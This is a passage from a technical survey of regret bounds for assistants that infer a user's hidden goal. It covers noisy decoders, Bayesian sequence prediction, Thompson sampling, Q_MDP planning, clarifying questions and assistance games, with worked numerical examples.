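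The hardness results do rule out a different kind of guarantee. Unless 3-SAT can be solved efficiently, no efficient assistant can guarantee a worst-case regret within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible. When a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, so any multiple of it is also 0. An assistant with such a guarantee would have to offer a correct solution to every solvable puzzle, which would give us an efficient method for solving 3-SAT.

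## When the agent's signals are noisy

The greedy assistant's guarantees depend on ruling out goals, which requires some actions to be impossible under some goals. Real users misclick and take detours, so almost any action is possible under any goal. An assistant that rules out a goal only when the agent's actions are impossible under it then never rules out any. The goals on its list keep a total probability of 1 however many offers the agent rejects, so the halving proof fails at its first step. The assistant also makes the same offer every time the agent returns to the same state.

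An assistant that treated slips as impossible and kept ruling out goals that the user's clicks contradict would soon rule out the true one. A user who takes a wrong turn in 5 per cent of clicks has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one wrong turn within ten clicks.

The exact posterior handles noise better because it can lower a goal's probability without ruling the goal out. Suppose a user wants one of two folders on opposite sides of a fork and turns the correct way 95 per cent of the time. A left turn multiplies the odds of the left-hand folder by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If that turn was a slip, the odds now favour the wrong folder, but they return to their earlier value once the user goes back and turns right. However, a run of slips can mislead the assistant for any number of rounds, so no cap on regret holds in every episode, and the guarantees for noisy agents limit only average regret.

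### Repeated readings of a fixed goal

A person who controls a robot through brain signals gives it many noisy readings of the same goal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this noise reduces performance. The person has one of K equally likely goals in mind for the whole episode. At each step a decoder, a program that classifies the brain signal, outputs one of the goals. Row i of its confusion matrix C lists the probabilities C_ij that it outputs goal j when the true goal is i.

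The robot's planner is given this matrix. At each step it picks the most likely goal based on the readings so far and acts as if that goal were certain. Its regret is the extra loss it incurs over T steps compared with an oracle that is given the true goal. The main question is therefore how many steps the planner spends on a wrong goal.

Suppose the true goal is i, but after t readings the planner prefers j. The readings must have been at least as probable under j as under i, so the ratio of the two probabilities is at least 1. The same is true of that ratio raised to any power s between 0 and 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average. If the readings are independent, the average here is a product of t equal factors, one for each reading:

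Σ C_im^(1−s) · C_jm^s,

where the sum runs over the labels m that the decoder can give. We can choose s to make this factor as small as possible. The Chernoff information of the pair, Γ_ij, is minus the natural logarithm of that smallest value. The planner therefore prefers j at step t with probability at most e^(−tΓ_ij), which shrinks by a constant factor with every reading.

Adding up these probabilities over all steps gives at most 1/(e^Γ_ij − 1), however long the episode lasts. Kim and colleagues then add up the wrong goals and average over the true ones:

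U_id = (1/K) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} 1/(e^Γ_ij − 1).

This is a limit on the expected number of wrong-goal steps. Multiplying it by the most that one such step can add to regret gives their limit on total regret.

For a decoder that distinguishes two goals with 70 per cent accuracy, the factor is smallest at s = 1/2, where it equals 2 · √(0.7 · 0.3), or about 0.9165. The Chernoff information is about 0.087, and U_id = 0.9165/0.0835, or about 11 wrong-goal steps.

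The actual number is lower. With two goals and equal error rates, the planner simply follows the majority of the readings. The lead of correct readings over incorrect ones is a random walk that drifts upwards, and the planner is wrong while the lead is negative and half the time when it is zero. For accuracy p, standard results on random walks give an expected total of

2p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)²

wrong-goal steps, or 2.6 at 70 per cent accuracy.

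| Accuracy with two goals | Chernoff information | Limit on wrong-goal steps, U_id | Expected wrong-goal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.511 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 48 | 12 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 0 | no limit | half of all steps |

The goal prior has one bit of entropy in every row of the table, so entropy alone no longer determines how much the assistant loses by not knowing the goal. The loss also depends on the quality of the signal.

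Identifying the goal among many candidates also takes time. Kim and colleagues use Fano's inequality to show that if there are K goals and each reading conveys an average of b bits about the goal, the planner is wrong at step t with probability at least 1 − (tb + 1)/log₂ K. With 1,024 goals and half a bit per reading, any planner spends an average of at least 7.65 steps on a wrong goal.

### Why the more accurate decoder can be the worse one

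If two goals have identical rows in the confusion matrix, the planner can never tell them apart from the readings. The true goal is one of these two with probability 2/K, and in that case the planner picks the wrong goal at least half the time on average. It therefore spends an average of at least T/K steps on a wrong goal, and its regret grows linearly with episode length. If all the rows differ, every pair of goals has positive Chernoff information and regret stays bounded. Kim and colleagues call this change from linear to bounded regret a phase transition.

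A decoder's accuracy doesn't determine which side of the transition it is on. Suppose a decoder for ten goals always recognizes eight of them but names one of the last two at random whenever either is the goal. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, and it leads the assistant to a wrong goal in a tenth of all steps on average, however long the episode lasts. Another decoder is right only half the time but spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine goals. Its factor is 7/9 for every pair of goals, so U_id is 31.5. In any episode longer than 315 steps, this second decoder is certain to have the lower expected number of wrong-goal steps.

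Kim and colleagues tested U_id in simulation, with a robot that moves towards one of several targets on a circle. They first built five artificial decoders for four goals. All five were 50 per cent accurate, but one pair of goals became progressively harder to tell apart from one decoder to the next. Regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 to 162.6.

They also found an example in recordings of electrical activity on the scalp (EEG) while people imagined movements. For one person, two decoders each classified 20 of 57 validation trials correctly (35.1 per cent), but U_id was 99.4 for one and 170.5 for the other. When the simulation used the decoders' errors on a later session, the regrets were 11.3 and 108.8, a 9.6-fold difference in the direction U_id had predicted.

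This example is weaker than it looks. The two decoders were no longer equally accurate on the later session, with 48.3 per cent for the better decoder and 34.7 per cent for the other. The validation set had only about 14 trials per movement, and Kim and colleagues themselves present the pair as an illustration.

Their regressions are better evidence. Across 17 classifiers of CIFAR-100 photographs, which used features such as colour, texture and shape, the logarithm of U_id explained 89 per cent of the variance in regret. Accuracy explained 70 per cent and added nothing once U_id was included. For decoders of the NinaPro hand-movement dataset, which used muscle signals, accelerometers, a sensor glove or tilt sensors, the figures were 76 per cent for the logarithm of U_id and 66 per cent for accuracy. Among pairs of decoders with similar accuracy, U_id predicted which had higher regret about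 77 per cent of the time in both datasets.

The advantage largely disappeared when all the decoders used the same kind of signal. In a larger EEG dataset, U_id correctly identified the worse of two equally accurate decoders only 56 per cent of the time, and did better than chance for 24 of 46 people. With NinaPro's muscle signals alone, accuracy ranked the decoders better than U_id did. The confusion matrices there came from so few trials that 338 of 440 had identical rows after smoothing, which made U_id infinite. A developer with little data could therefore reject a usable decoder because its U_id was infinite.

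Regret stayed within the limit U_id in all 36 conditions of the smaller EEG dataset, where the median regret was 13 per cent of the limit. In the larger dataset, it stayed within the limit in 1,367 of 1,594 conditions. Kim and colleagues attribute the violations to chance, since they averaged only 120 episodes per condition and had to estimate the confusion matrices.

The proof also assumes that a step adds no regret whenever the planner has the right goal. This isn't quite true in the reaching task, because a robot that has been heading for the wrong target still has to travel back. The detour adds a limited amount of regret to each mistake, so total regret should stay bounded, but the bound may need a larger constant.

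The most doubtful assumption is that the readings are independent. Brain signals change gradually, so a misleading reading is likely to be followed by another. Suppose the decoder with 70 per cent accuracy gives each reading ten times in a row. The planner then spends about 26 steps on the wrong goal, more than twice the upper bound of 11. Correlation makes the upper bound too low in this example, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their bounds conservative.

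A file dialog has the opposite problem. The user makes each choice once and then leaves, so the assistant may never get a second signal about it. A limit that holds for arbitrarily long episodes is of little use if the episode ends after four clicks.

### When even the omniscient assistant mispredicts

In the reaching task, an assistant that knows the goal makes no mistakes. But when the task is to predict a careless user's next action, the user rejects some offers even from an assistant that knows the goal. Regret is the number of rejections the actual assistant gets beyond those.

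In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proved an upper bound on such excess errors. A predictor sees a sequence of symbols and has a list of candidate probability distributions, one of which generates the sequence. It averages the candidates, weighting each by its posterior probability, and predicts the most likely symbol. If the symbols are the agent's actions and each goal supplies one candidate, this predictor is the greedy assistant with the exact posterior. The omniscient assistant corresponds to a predictor that knows the true distribution.

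Let E be the informed predictor's expected number of errors, and let L = ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true candidate. Hutter's limit is

excess errors ≤ L + √(4EL + L²).

With 1,024 equally likely goals, L is about 6.93, which gives the following limits:

| Expected errors of the omniscient assistant | Limit on the actual assistant's excess errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 60 |
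| 10,000 | 534 |

In the first row, the agent is fully predictable once the assistant knows the goal. Hutter points out that a simpler argument then gives a limit of log₂(1/w), which is 10 here and the same as the cap for helper-action MDPs. As the agent becomes more erratic, the number of excess errors can rise, but it falls as a share of the omniscient assistant's own loss, to about 5 per cent in the last row.

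The square root appears because a bad prediction can now raise the chance of error only slightly while also teaching the assistant little. Say the most likely action has probability y, but the assistant predicts another action whose probability is y − x. This raises its chance of error by x. For the assistant to prefer the wrong action, its probabilities must differ from the true ones, and Hutter shows that the sum of the squared differences must be at least x²/2. The expected total of these sums over the whole sequence is at most L. If x is 0.1, one bad prediction can add as little as 0.005 to that total, so the bound allows many of them.

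### Two goals that are nearly alike

Consider an agent with two equally likely goals. Under one goal it usually goes left and under the other it usually goes right, and in both cases it takes its usual direction with probability p. The difference between the two probabilities is d = 2p − 1, which is also the extra chance of error when the assistant backs the wrong goal. The random walk from the decoder example gives the assistant's expected regret in a very long episode:

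regret = 1/(2d).

If the agent never slips, d is 1 and the regret is half a misprediction, which is half the prior's one bit of entropy and matches the limit for the exact posterior in helper-action MDPs. If the agent goes its usual way 70 per cent of the time, d is 0.4 and the regret is 1.25 mispredictions. Regret is bounded as long as d stays fixed, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for goals that the readings can separate.

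But 1/(2d) has no upper limit as d shrinks. In practice, regret is limited because the episode ends. Over 10,000 rounds, the assistant makes about 5 extra mispredictions if the agent goes its usual way 55 per cent of the time. At 50.5 per cent it makes about 26, which is close to the worst possible. At 50.05 per cent it makes only about 5 again, because although it is still unsure of the goal at the end, backing the wrong one adds few mispredictions.

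In an episode a hundred times as long, the regret can be about ten times as large, again when the goals are just different enough to matter but too similar to tell apart quickly. So regret grows with the square root of time when we don't fix the difference between the goals in advance. When the regret is 26, Hutter's formula gives an upper limit of about 118.

The formula also holds only if predictions don't influence what happens next. It therefore applies to an agent with fixed habits, but not to one who accepts whichever of two suitable routes the assistant proposes.

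The candidate list must also contain the true distribution or one close to it, so the assistant needs to know roughly how often the agent slips. If the nearest candidate differs from the truth by a total divergence of c over the episode, L increases by c. Suppose there are 1,024 goals and the agent slips in 10 per cent of its 1,000 actions, but every candidate has a slip rate of 5 per cent. If there is only one way to slip, c is about 20.7, and the limit on excess errors rises from 60 to 136.

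Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extended the result to mistakes of different sizes. The same formula holds for any losses between 0 and 1, with the informed predictor's total expected loss in place of E. An earlier limit by Merhav and Feder was √(2nL) for n predictions. With our 1,024 goals and 1,000 predictions, of which the informed predictor gets 100 wrong, their limit is 118 and Hutter's is 60. Merhav and Feder's limit can be lower when the informed predictor is wrong most of the time, but never by more than a factor of √2 and an additive constant.

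### When the assistant must act to learn

So far, the assistant has received evidence no matter what it did. In many problems, however, the assistant sees only the result of the help it chose, so it learns nothing about any kind of help it never tries.

In Thompson sampling, the assistant draws one possibility at random from its posterior in each round and does what would be best if that possibility were true. Its probability of trying each kind of help therefore equals the probability it assigns to that kind being best. As evidence builds up, it chooses poor options less often.

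Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, limited its regret by comparing what each round costs with what it teaches. Their information ratio is

(expected regret in the round)² / (expected information about the best action).

If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

√(Γ · H(A\*) · T),

where H(A\*) is the entropy of the best action, measured here with natural logarithms. (Γ is a different quantity from Chernoff information, although both papers use the same letter.)

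The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which implies that the regret in each round is at most √(Γ · information gained in that round). For a fixed total amount of information, the sum of these square roots over T rounds is largest when every round gains the same amount, so the total regret is at most √(Γ · T · total information gained). That total can't exceed H(A\*), the initial uncertainty about which action is best.

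Russo and Van Roy show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, Γ is at most half the number of actions. With ten actions, each equally likely to be the best, the limit on regret over 1,000 rounds is about 107. If the assistant already gives one action a 90 per cent chance of being best and divides the rest equally among the others, the limit falls to about 52. The entropy measures uncertainty about the best action, not the goal, so uncertainty among goals that all call for the same action doesn't increase it.

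*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the Thompson sampling bound to any algorithm, using that algorithm's own information ratio. But the bound's dependence on the time horizon T is hard to remove. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) derives regret bounds that depend on the loss of the best action, much as Hutter's do, but reports that Thompson sampling's regret is not fully independent of T.

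### Why entropy has no square root in helper-action MDPs

In a helper-action MDP, the greedy assistant learns at least one bit about the goal from every misprediction. Its regret therefore grows at most in proportion to the information it gains, and the goal's entropy limits the total regret no matter how many rounds there are.

In the problems that Russo and Van Roy study, the information gained in a round limits only the square of the regret. When Γ is 1, an action that loses 0.1 on average may provide as little as 0.01 units of information, and one that loses 0.01 may provide as little as 0.0001. An assistant that loses ten times less per round can therefore learn a hundred times more slowly. If it has one unit of information to gain, it could lose 0.1 in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 10, or 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, for a total of 100. Entropy still limits the regret, but a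 longer episode allows smaller, more numerous losses that can add up to a larger total.

### Paying for information

A designer can also make regret proportional to information by choosing the assistant's objective. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2026), in *C-IDS*, study a robot that can't see which of several contexts it is in. In one of their examples, the robot stands on a line with a valuable target at one end and a detector at the other. It doesn't know which end is which, but it can spend a step sensing before it moves. Their method picks the policy with the highest value of

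expected reward + τ · expected information about the context,

where τ is the price that the designer puts on a unit of information.

The policy that looks best on current beliefs gives up no expected reward, so the chosen policy can give up at most τ for each unit of information it gains. With N possible contexts, the total it gives up over all episodes is therefore at most τ · log N. This has the same form as the entropy limit for helper-action MDPs, with no square root and no dependence on time.

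However, the sum measures how much reward the robot loses compared with the best policy for someone with the same beliefs. A robot that never explored or learned would lose nothing by this measure, so the bound covers only the reward lost by exploring. When Shi, Dorothy and Fu compare their robot with one that knows the context, their bound on full regret again grows as √(K · log N) over K episodes, multiplied by the episode length, the largest reward and some further factors. The analysis also assumes that the context is the same in every episode.

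In a simulation with two contexts and episodes of 20 steps, the method earned an average return of 10.6, while two standard planners that treated the context as one more hidden variable earned −3.6 and −6.5. The planner that earned −6.5 still had a full bit of uncertainty about the context at the end, so it had learned nothing about which of the two contexts it was in.

*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to several agents at once. An orchestrator assigns work to language-model agents, and each agent has a hidden persona, a goal or preference that governs how it responds. The system, HARP, keeps a separate posterior over each agent's persona. In every episode it draws one persona per agent, plans as if these were correct, and updates the posteriors from the agents' responses.

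Separate posteriors save a great deal of memory. For ten agents with four possible personas each, HARP stores 40 probabilities, while a table of all combinations would need more than a million. Nothing is lost if the personas are independent in the prior, each agent's response depends only on its own persona, and the personas don't affect how the environment changes. Under these conditions, each agent contributes a term to the regret limit that grows as

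√(number of personas · entropy of the persona prior · number of episodes).

HARP can still get stuck. If one assignment is best for nearly every combination of personas, and agents respond to it the same way whatever their personas, the orchestrator keeps choosing it and its beliefs don't change. For example, a taxi dispatcher who offers only short trips never finds out which drivers would refuse long ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues prove that identifying the personas can then take exponentially many episodes. The average regret may still be small, because the repeated assignment suits most combinations, but it serves agents with a rare combination poorly. The variant HARP+ adds a bonus for assignments whose rewards differ between the candidate personas, which limits the early loss to a constant.

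Shi, Wang and colleagues tested HARP+ in a game designed to satisfy their three conditions, in which three agents with four possible personas contributed to a common fund. With each of the four language models they tried, HARP+ had the lowest average regret of any method without access to the true personas. In open-ended dialogue, where they could neither impose nor check the conditions, the orchestrator's beliefs changed in response to the evidence, but its score didn't improve.

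## When help can do harm, questions cost something or goals change

In a helper-action MDP, each misprediction loses the assistant one bonus and at least halves the probability mass of the remaining goals. The entropy limit depends on both facts. Fern and colleagues have no comparable guarantees for a general hidden-goal MDP, where one mistake can lose much more than a bonus and an assistant can keep losing reward without learning anything. Dropping the assumptions one at a time shows how this happens.

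### Harm that ends and harm that lasts

Suppose a rejected offer costs the agent an amount L, perhaps because reading and dismissing a bad suggestion takes time. Each misprediction then loses 1 + L against the omniscient assistant. The halving argument still caps the number of mispredictions, so the greedy assistant's expected regret is at most

(1 + L) · H(I).

A fixed penalty therefore only multiplies the limit, but it sometimes gives the assistant a reason to do nothing. If the agent accepts an offer with probability p, the offer earns p − L · (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the assistant should stay silent unless it is at least 75 per cent sure that the agent will accept. In the regular folder tree, where the agent accepts each offer with probability 1/2, this assistant would lose 1 per level by staying silent and 2 per level by making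 offers.

Lasting harm is worse because the loss from a single mistake can grow with the length of the episode. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and the assistant must open one of two gates on its first move, which locks the other for good. If it opens the wrong one, the agent can't earn any of the later bonuses. In an episode of m rounds, every assistant that doesn't know the goal loses m/2 on average, even though the goal prior has only one bit of entropy and the assistant makes at most one mistake.

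### Good advice that the agent refuses

The helper-action MDP also assumes that the agent accepts every useful offer. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) studied agents with biases that make them refuse good advice. In one simulation, agents plan a day trip from a list of 100 sights, and about half of them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If such an agent refused a distant museum, an assistant that didn't know about this habit might wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes museums.

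De Peuter and Kaski's assistant holds joint beliefs about the agent's tastes and biases. It plans with a tree search in which each simulated run draws one possible agent from those beliefs and simulates its reactions. If different kinds of agent would react differently to a piece of advice, the search credits that advice for what the reaction would reveal. This assistant did better than both one that assumed no agent had the bias and one that assumed every agent did.

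If the biases are fixed habits, we can extend the halving argument to them by treating each combination of a goal and a habit as a separate goal. With N goals and two possible habits, the cap rises from log₂ N to log₂ N + 1. But the cap applies only to the number of refusals, so an agent that never considers distant sights may accept every offer and still end up with a poor trip.

An assistant with direct control could add the museum on its own, but then the agent could no longer block a bad change. De Peuter and Kaski compared the two approaches in a second simulation, where an agent manages a shop's stock. Assistants that only gave advice earned an average of 185.5, and those that could also act directly earned 175.0. An omniscient assistant that made every decision earned 187.6, and unassisted agents earned 123.7. The gap between the advice-only and omniscient assistants is well within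 the margin of error for 20 runs. However, the simulated agents followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to predict them, and real people would fit it less well.

### Waiting for a user who stays silent

An assistant has to send a report to one of two colleagues with the same name, each equally likely to be the right one. The right choice earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10, and either ends the episode. The assistant can also phone the user and ask, which loses 1 point, or wait a round in case the user clarifies, which loses 0.5. The user is in a meeting and will answer the phone but won't do anything unprompted.

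For hidden-goal MDPs in general, Fern and colleagues used a rule called Q_MDP, which comes from earlier work on partially observable problems. For each goal g, let Q_g(s, a) be the expected total reward if the assistant takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible with full knowledge of g. The rule picks the action with the highest average over goals:

Σ P(g | history) · Q_g(s, a).

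Unlike the coarsened rule, Q_MDP uses the exact posterior and can handle rewards of any size. But it values every action as if the goal will become known straight after it. In the example, its values are:

- send to either colleague: (1/2) · 10 − (1/2) · 10 = 0
- wait: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5
- ask: 10 − 1 = 9

So the assistant waits. The user does nothing, so the assistant's beliefs stay the same and it waits again. Its regret grows by 0.5 per round with no limit, even though a single question would reveal the goal for a regret of 1. If there is a deadline, the assistant waits until the last round and then guesses. The table assumes a deadline of 21 rounds.

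| Assistant | What it does | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | phones, then sends | 1 |
| Guesses | sends at once | 10 |
| Q_MDP | waits 20 rounds, then guesses | 20 |

Entropy alone cannot bound the Q_MDP assistant's regret, because each wait adds regret and provides no information. The guessing assistant does better here because it at least stops waiting.

Waiting is sometimes better than asking. If the user clarifies the goal with probability q in each round, waiting for the clarification loses 0.5/q on average. That is less than the penalty for asking when q is above 1/2, but it comes to 5 when q is 0.1. Fern and colleagues expected q to be high in practice, since people's actions usually reveal their goals quickly. They also point out that Q_MDP often leads the assistant to do nothing when the goal is very uncertain, which doesn't hold the agent up. In the example, though, the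 agent depends on the assistant to act.

### Averaging over goals or betting on one

Q_MDP's strength is that it looks for actions that suit several goals at once. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a form of Thompson sampling in which the assistant draws one goal and acts on it throughout. The main test is a puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors.

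In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The first is the quickest way to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. The second leads to both gems. The Q_MDP assistant opens the second door, while the assistant that samples a goal opens the first 66 per cent of the time.

Made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the person wants the blue gem with probability 2/3. The risky door leads to the blue gem in 5 steps, and the safe door leads to either gem in 7. If we count an unreachable gem as 100 steps, the risky door averages (2/3) · 5 + (1/3) · 100, or about 37 steps, while the safe door takes 7. A sampler that has drawn "blue" compares only 5 steps with 7, so it chooses the risky door.

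Across the puzzles, sampling produced plans 9 per cent longer than Q_MDP did. In a household simulator, its plans were 22 per cent longer and required 33 per cent more effort from the person. Sampling did better in one puzzle, where the person's odd moves had led the robot to favour the wrong goal. Q_MDP did the wrong thing every time there, while the sampler sometimes drew the right goal by chance.

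Neither Q_MDP nor the sampling rule would have the assistant phone the user about the report. Q_MDP assumes the answer will arrive without asking, and a sampler that has settled on one colleague has no uncertainty left to resolve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend planning over beliefs instead, so that the assistant considers how its actions would change what it knows.

### Looking a few steps ahead

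Fern and colleagues had proposed a limited version of this. Their look-ahead search estimates the value of an action as follows:

1. Draw a goal from the current posterior.
2. Simulate the action and the agent's response under that goal.
3. Update the posterior as the assistant would after seeing that response.
4. Find the best next action from there, by repeating these steps or, at the maximum depth, by using Q_MDP.
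5. Repeat with several draws and average the results.

They didn't test the search on questions, but they expected a small amount of look-ahead to be enough for them.

In the report example, looking one step ahead leaves waiting and asking tied. After a simulated wait, the beliefs are unchanged and Q_MDP again gives waiting a value of 9.5, so the wait is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. After a simulated question, the assistant knows the recipient, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. With two steps, waiting is worth only 8.5, so the assistant asks.

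In general, each extra step of search lowers the estimate for waiting by the loss from one wait. If that loss were only 0.1, the search would need ten steps before it selected the question. With four actions and two draws for each, a full ten-step search has more than a billion endpoints. Small, repeated losses are therefore the hardest for this kind of search to detect.

Using Q_MDP at the end of the search causes the problem because it overestimates the reward the assistant can get while the goal is unknown. We could instead assume that the assistant stops learning at that point and makes the best choice on its current beliefs. This underestimates the reward, but here it immediately favors asking. Sending the report without more information is worth 0, so waiting is worth −0.5 and asking a question is worth 9.

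### What a question is worth

This comparison leads to a standard idea from decision theory, the value of information. For a question, it is

(expected reward of the best action after the answer) − (expected reward of the best action now).

An assistant should ask a question when this difference is greater than the cost of asking. In the example, the difference is 10 and the cost is 1.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this test into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the answers that users with those intentions would give, updates the weights, and scores the best action it could then take. It puts the best question to the user if doing so is worth more, after costs, than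 acting straight away. In a test on household tasks, with a language model playing the users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks when the expected drop in entropy outweighs a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily, which keeps the robot from pestering people. But entropy doesn't measure how much a wrong choice would lose. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent sure who should get the report, which is an entropy of only 0.08 bits. If a wrong choice loses 10, sending now is worth 9.8 and asking is worth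 9, so it should send. If the report is confidential and a wrong choice loses 1,000, sending now is worth −0.1, so it should ask. The entropy is the same in both cases, so no entropy threshold can give the right decision in both.

Shortcuts that ignore unlikely goals have a similar weakness. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that chooses between carrying out an instruction and asking a yes-or-no question about features such as colour or size. It first keeps only the most likely interpretations, enough to make up 90 per cent of its belief, then values acting as the probability of success times the reward. Dropping the other interpretations saves computation, but the calculation counts a mistake only as a missed reward, not as damage. In the confidential case, an assistant using this rule would drop the 1 per cent possibility and send the report.

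Looking only one question ahead can also fail. Suppose the recipient is equally likely to be any of four colleagues, the assistant can ask only yes-or-no questions, and it can drop the task for a reward of 0. Sending now is worth −5. After one question, two colleagues are left and sending is worth 0, so asking seems to leave the assistant 1 worse off than dropping the task. Two questions would identify the recipient and give a net reward of 8, but an assistant that expects to act after the next answer never asks the first question. REVOIR also compares acting now with acting after one answer, but it can ask open questions such as "Who is it for?", which would avoid the problem here.

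*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (2025) uses one-step look-ahead to decide whether to ask a question or fire at a hidden target. The stated reason is that full planning is PSPACE-hard, and the paper reports that the shortcut works well in practice.

An assistant can sometimes learn the user's goal at a smaller penalty by acting and being corrected than by asking. Suppose the user notices when the report goes to the wrong colleague and can recall it without damage, at a penalty of x. Guessing then has an average penalty of x/2, which is less than the phone call's penalty of 1 when x is below 2. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let REVOIR take such corrections into account, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. The helper-action MDP is an extreme case, because every offer also serves as a question and the agent's refusal is a correction.

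### A goal that changes along the way

If the agent changes its goal mid-episode, the greedy assistant may already have ruled out the new one. Its list of possible goals can then become empty, as can also happen when the true goal was never on the list.

We can extend the halving argument to a few changes by putting whole schedules on the list, such as "wood until round 30, then gold". If the agent has N possible goals and changes its mind k times in m rounds, the number of schedules is

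C(m − 1, k) · N · (N − 1)ᵏ,

where C(m − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose the rounds after which the goal changes. With a flat prior, the cap on mispredictions is the logarithm of this number. For eight goals and two changes in 100 rounds, there are about 1.9 million schedules, so the greedy assistant makes at most 20 mispredictions. With a fixed goal, the cap would be 3.

If the goal can change after every round, there are 8¹⁰⁰ schedules and the cap is 300, which is too high to be informative for an episode of 100 rounds. An assistant that makes its offer before the agent acts can't expect to do well in that case unless it first sees some sign of the new goal, because the agent's earlier actions may reveal nothing about that goal.

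### When people act in order to be understood

In a hidden-goal MDP, the agent behaves the same way whatever kind of assistant it has, but people adapt to their assistants. Someone who knows that a robot is watching may choose an action partly for what the robot will learn from it. An assistance game models this situation. The person and the assistant share the same reward and both choose their strategies, but only the person knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". If we fix the person's strategy, the assistant faces an ordinary partially observable planning problem.

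*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example of how much the person's signals can matter. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants either a tall shape, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a low shape, which needs blocks only at the side.

A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and picks at random among equally good moves. Someone who wants the low shape always places a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall one does so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the low shape is b, its posterior after a block at the side is

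2b/(1 + b).

This is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. With b = 0.2 it is 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. A person who wants the low shape therefore cannot stop the robot from completing the tall one. In a helper-action MDP this error would have counted as one misprediction, but here the robot's block stays in place.

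Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to think about how a literal robot would react. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to start with a block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. A block at the side therefore signals the low shape, and the robot can act on it even with a strong prior for the tall one. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals the goal in a single step. In those games, Q_MDP's assumption that the goal is about to become known is correct, so a two-player version of the rule finds an optimal pair of strategies.

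The method can also lead the robot to mistake an ordinary move for a signal. A person who wants the tall shape but doesn't know the convention might start with a block at the side, which is an equally good move for someone working alone. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of objection but argue that their robot still gives people more control over the result.

### A new preference in every round

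In the assistance games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person's preference can change in every round. The person acts first, so the assistant gets a signal before it has to help. The assistant also observes the reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

As a formula, their regret over T rounds is

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward of the actual pair).

Here α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as before. If the best pair would have earned 900 in 1,000 rounds, a team that earned 569 would have no regret.

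The gap between this benchmark and an omniscient assistant depends on how much the person's actions can signal. Suppose there are four equally common preferences, each calling for a different response, and the person has two buttons. An omniscient assistant would earn 1 in every round. The best pair can serve only two of the four preferences, so it earns 1/2 on average, and a team needs only about 0.32 per round to have no regret. But the benchmark is more demanding in another way, because it also optimizes the person's strategy, while Fern and Tadepalli's omniscient assistant has to take the agent as it is.

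The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of choosing which responses to make available. The assistant's strategy works like a menu, where each of the person's actions calls up one response. If those actions serve only as signals, the best menu of k responses is the one that satisfies the preferences that come up most often. This is the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks k sets to cover as many items as possible. A simple method adds the most useful response each time. At every step, at least one response from the best menu would close 1/k of the remaining gap to that menu's total, so after k steps the gap is at most

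(1 − 1/k)ᵏ < 1/e

of that total. The method therefore achieves at least 63 per cent of the best result. Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues translated the coverage problem into an assistance game to obtain the same limit there.

The growth rates come from the need to coordinate. In their scheme, the person runs a learning method that picks strategies for both sides, and then plays the person's half. The assistant must find the other half by trial and error, and start adapting again whenever the person's method changes its choice. Following a target that changes S times costs about √(T · S) in lost reward. The method is designed to change only about √T times, so the loss is about

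√(T · √T) = T^(3/4).

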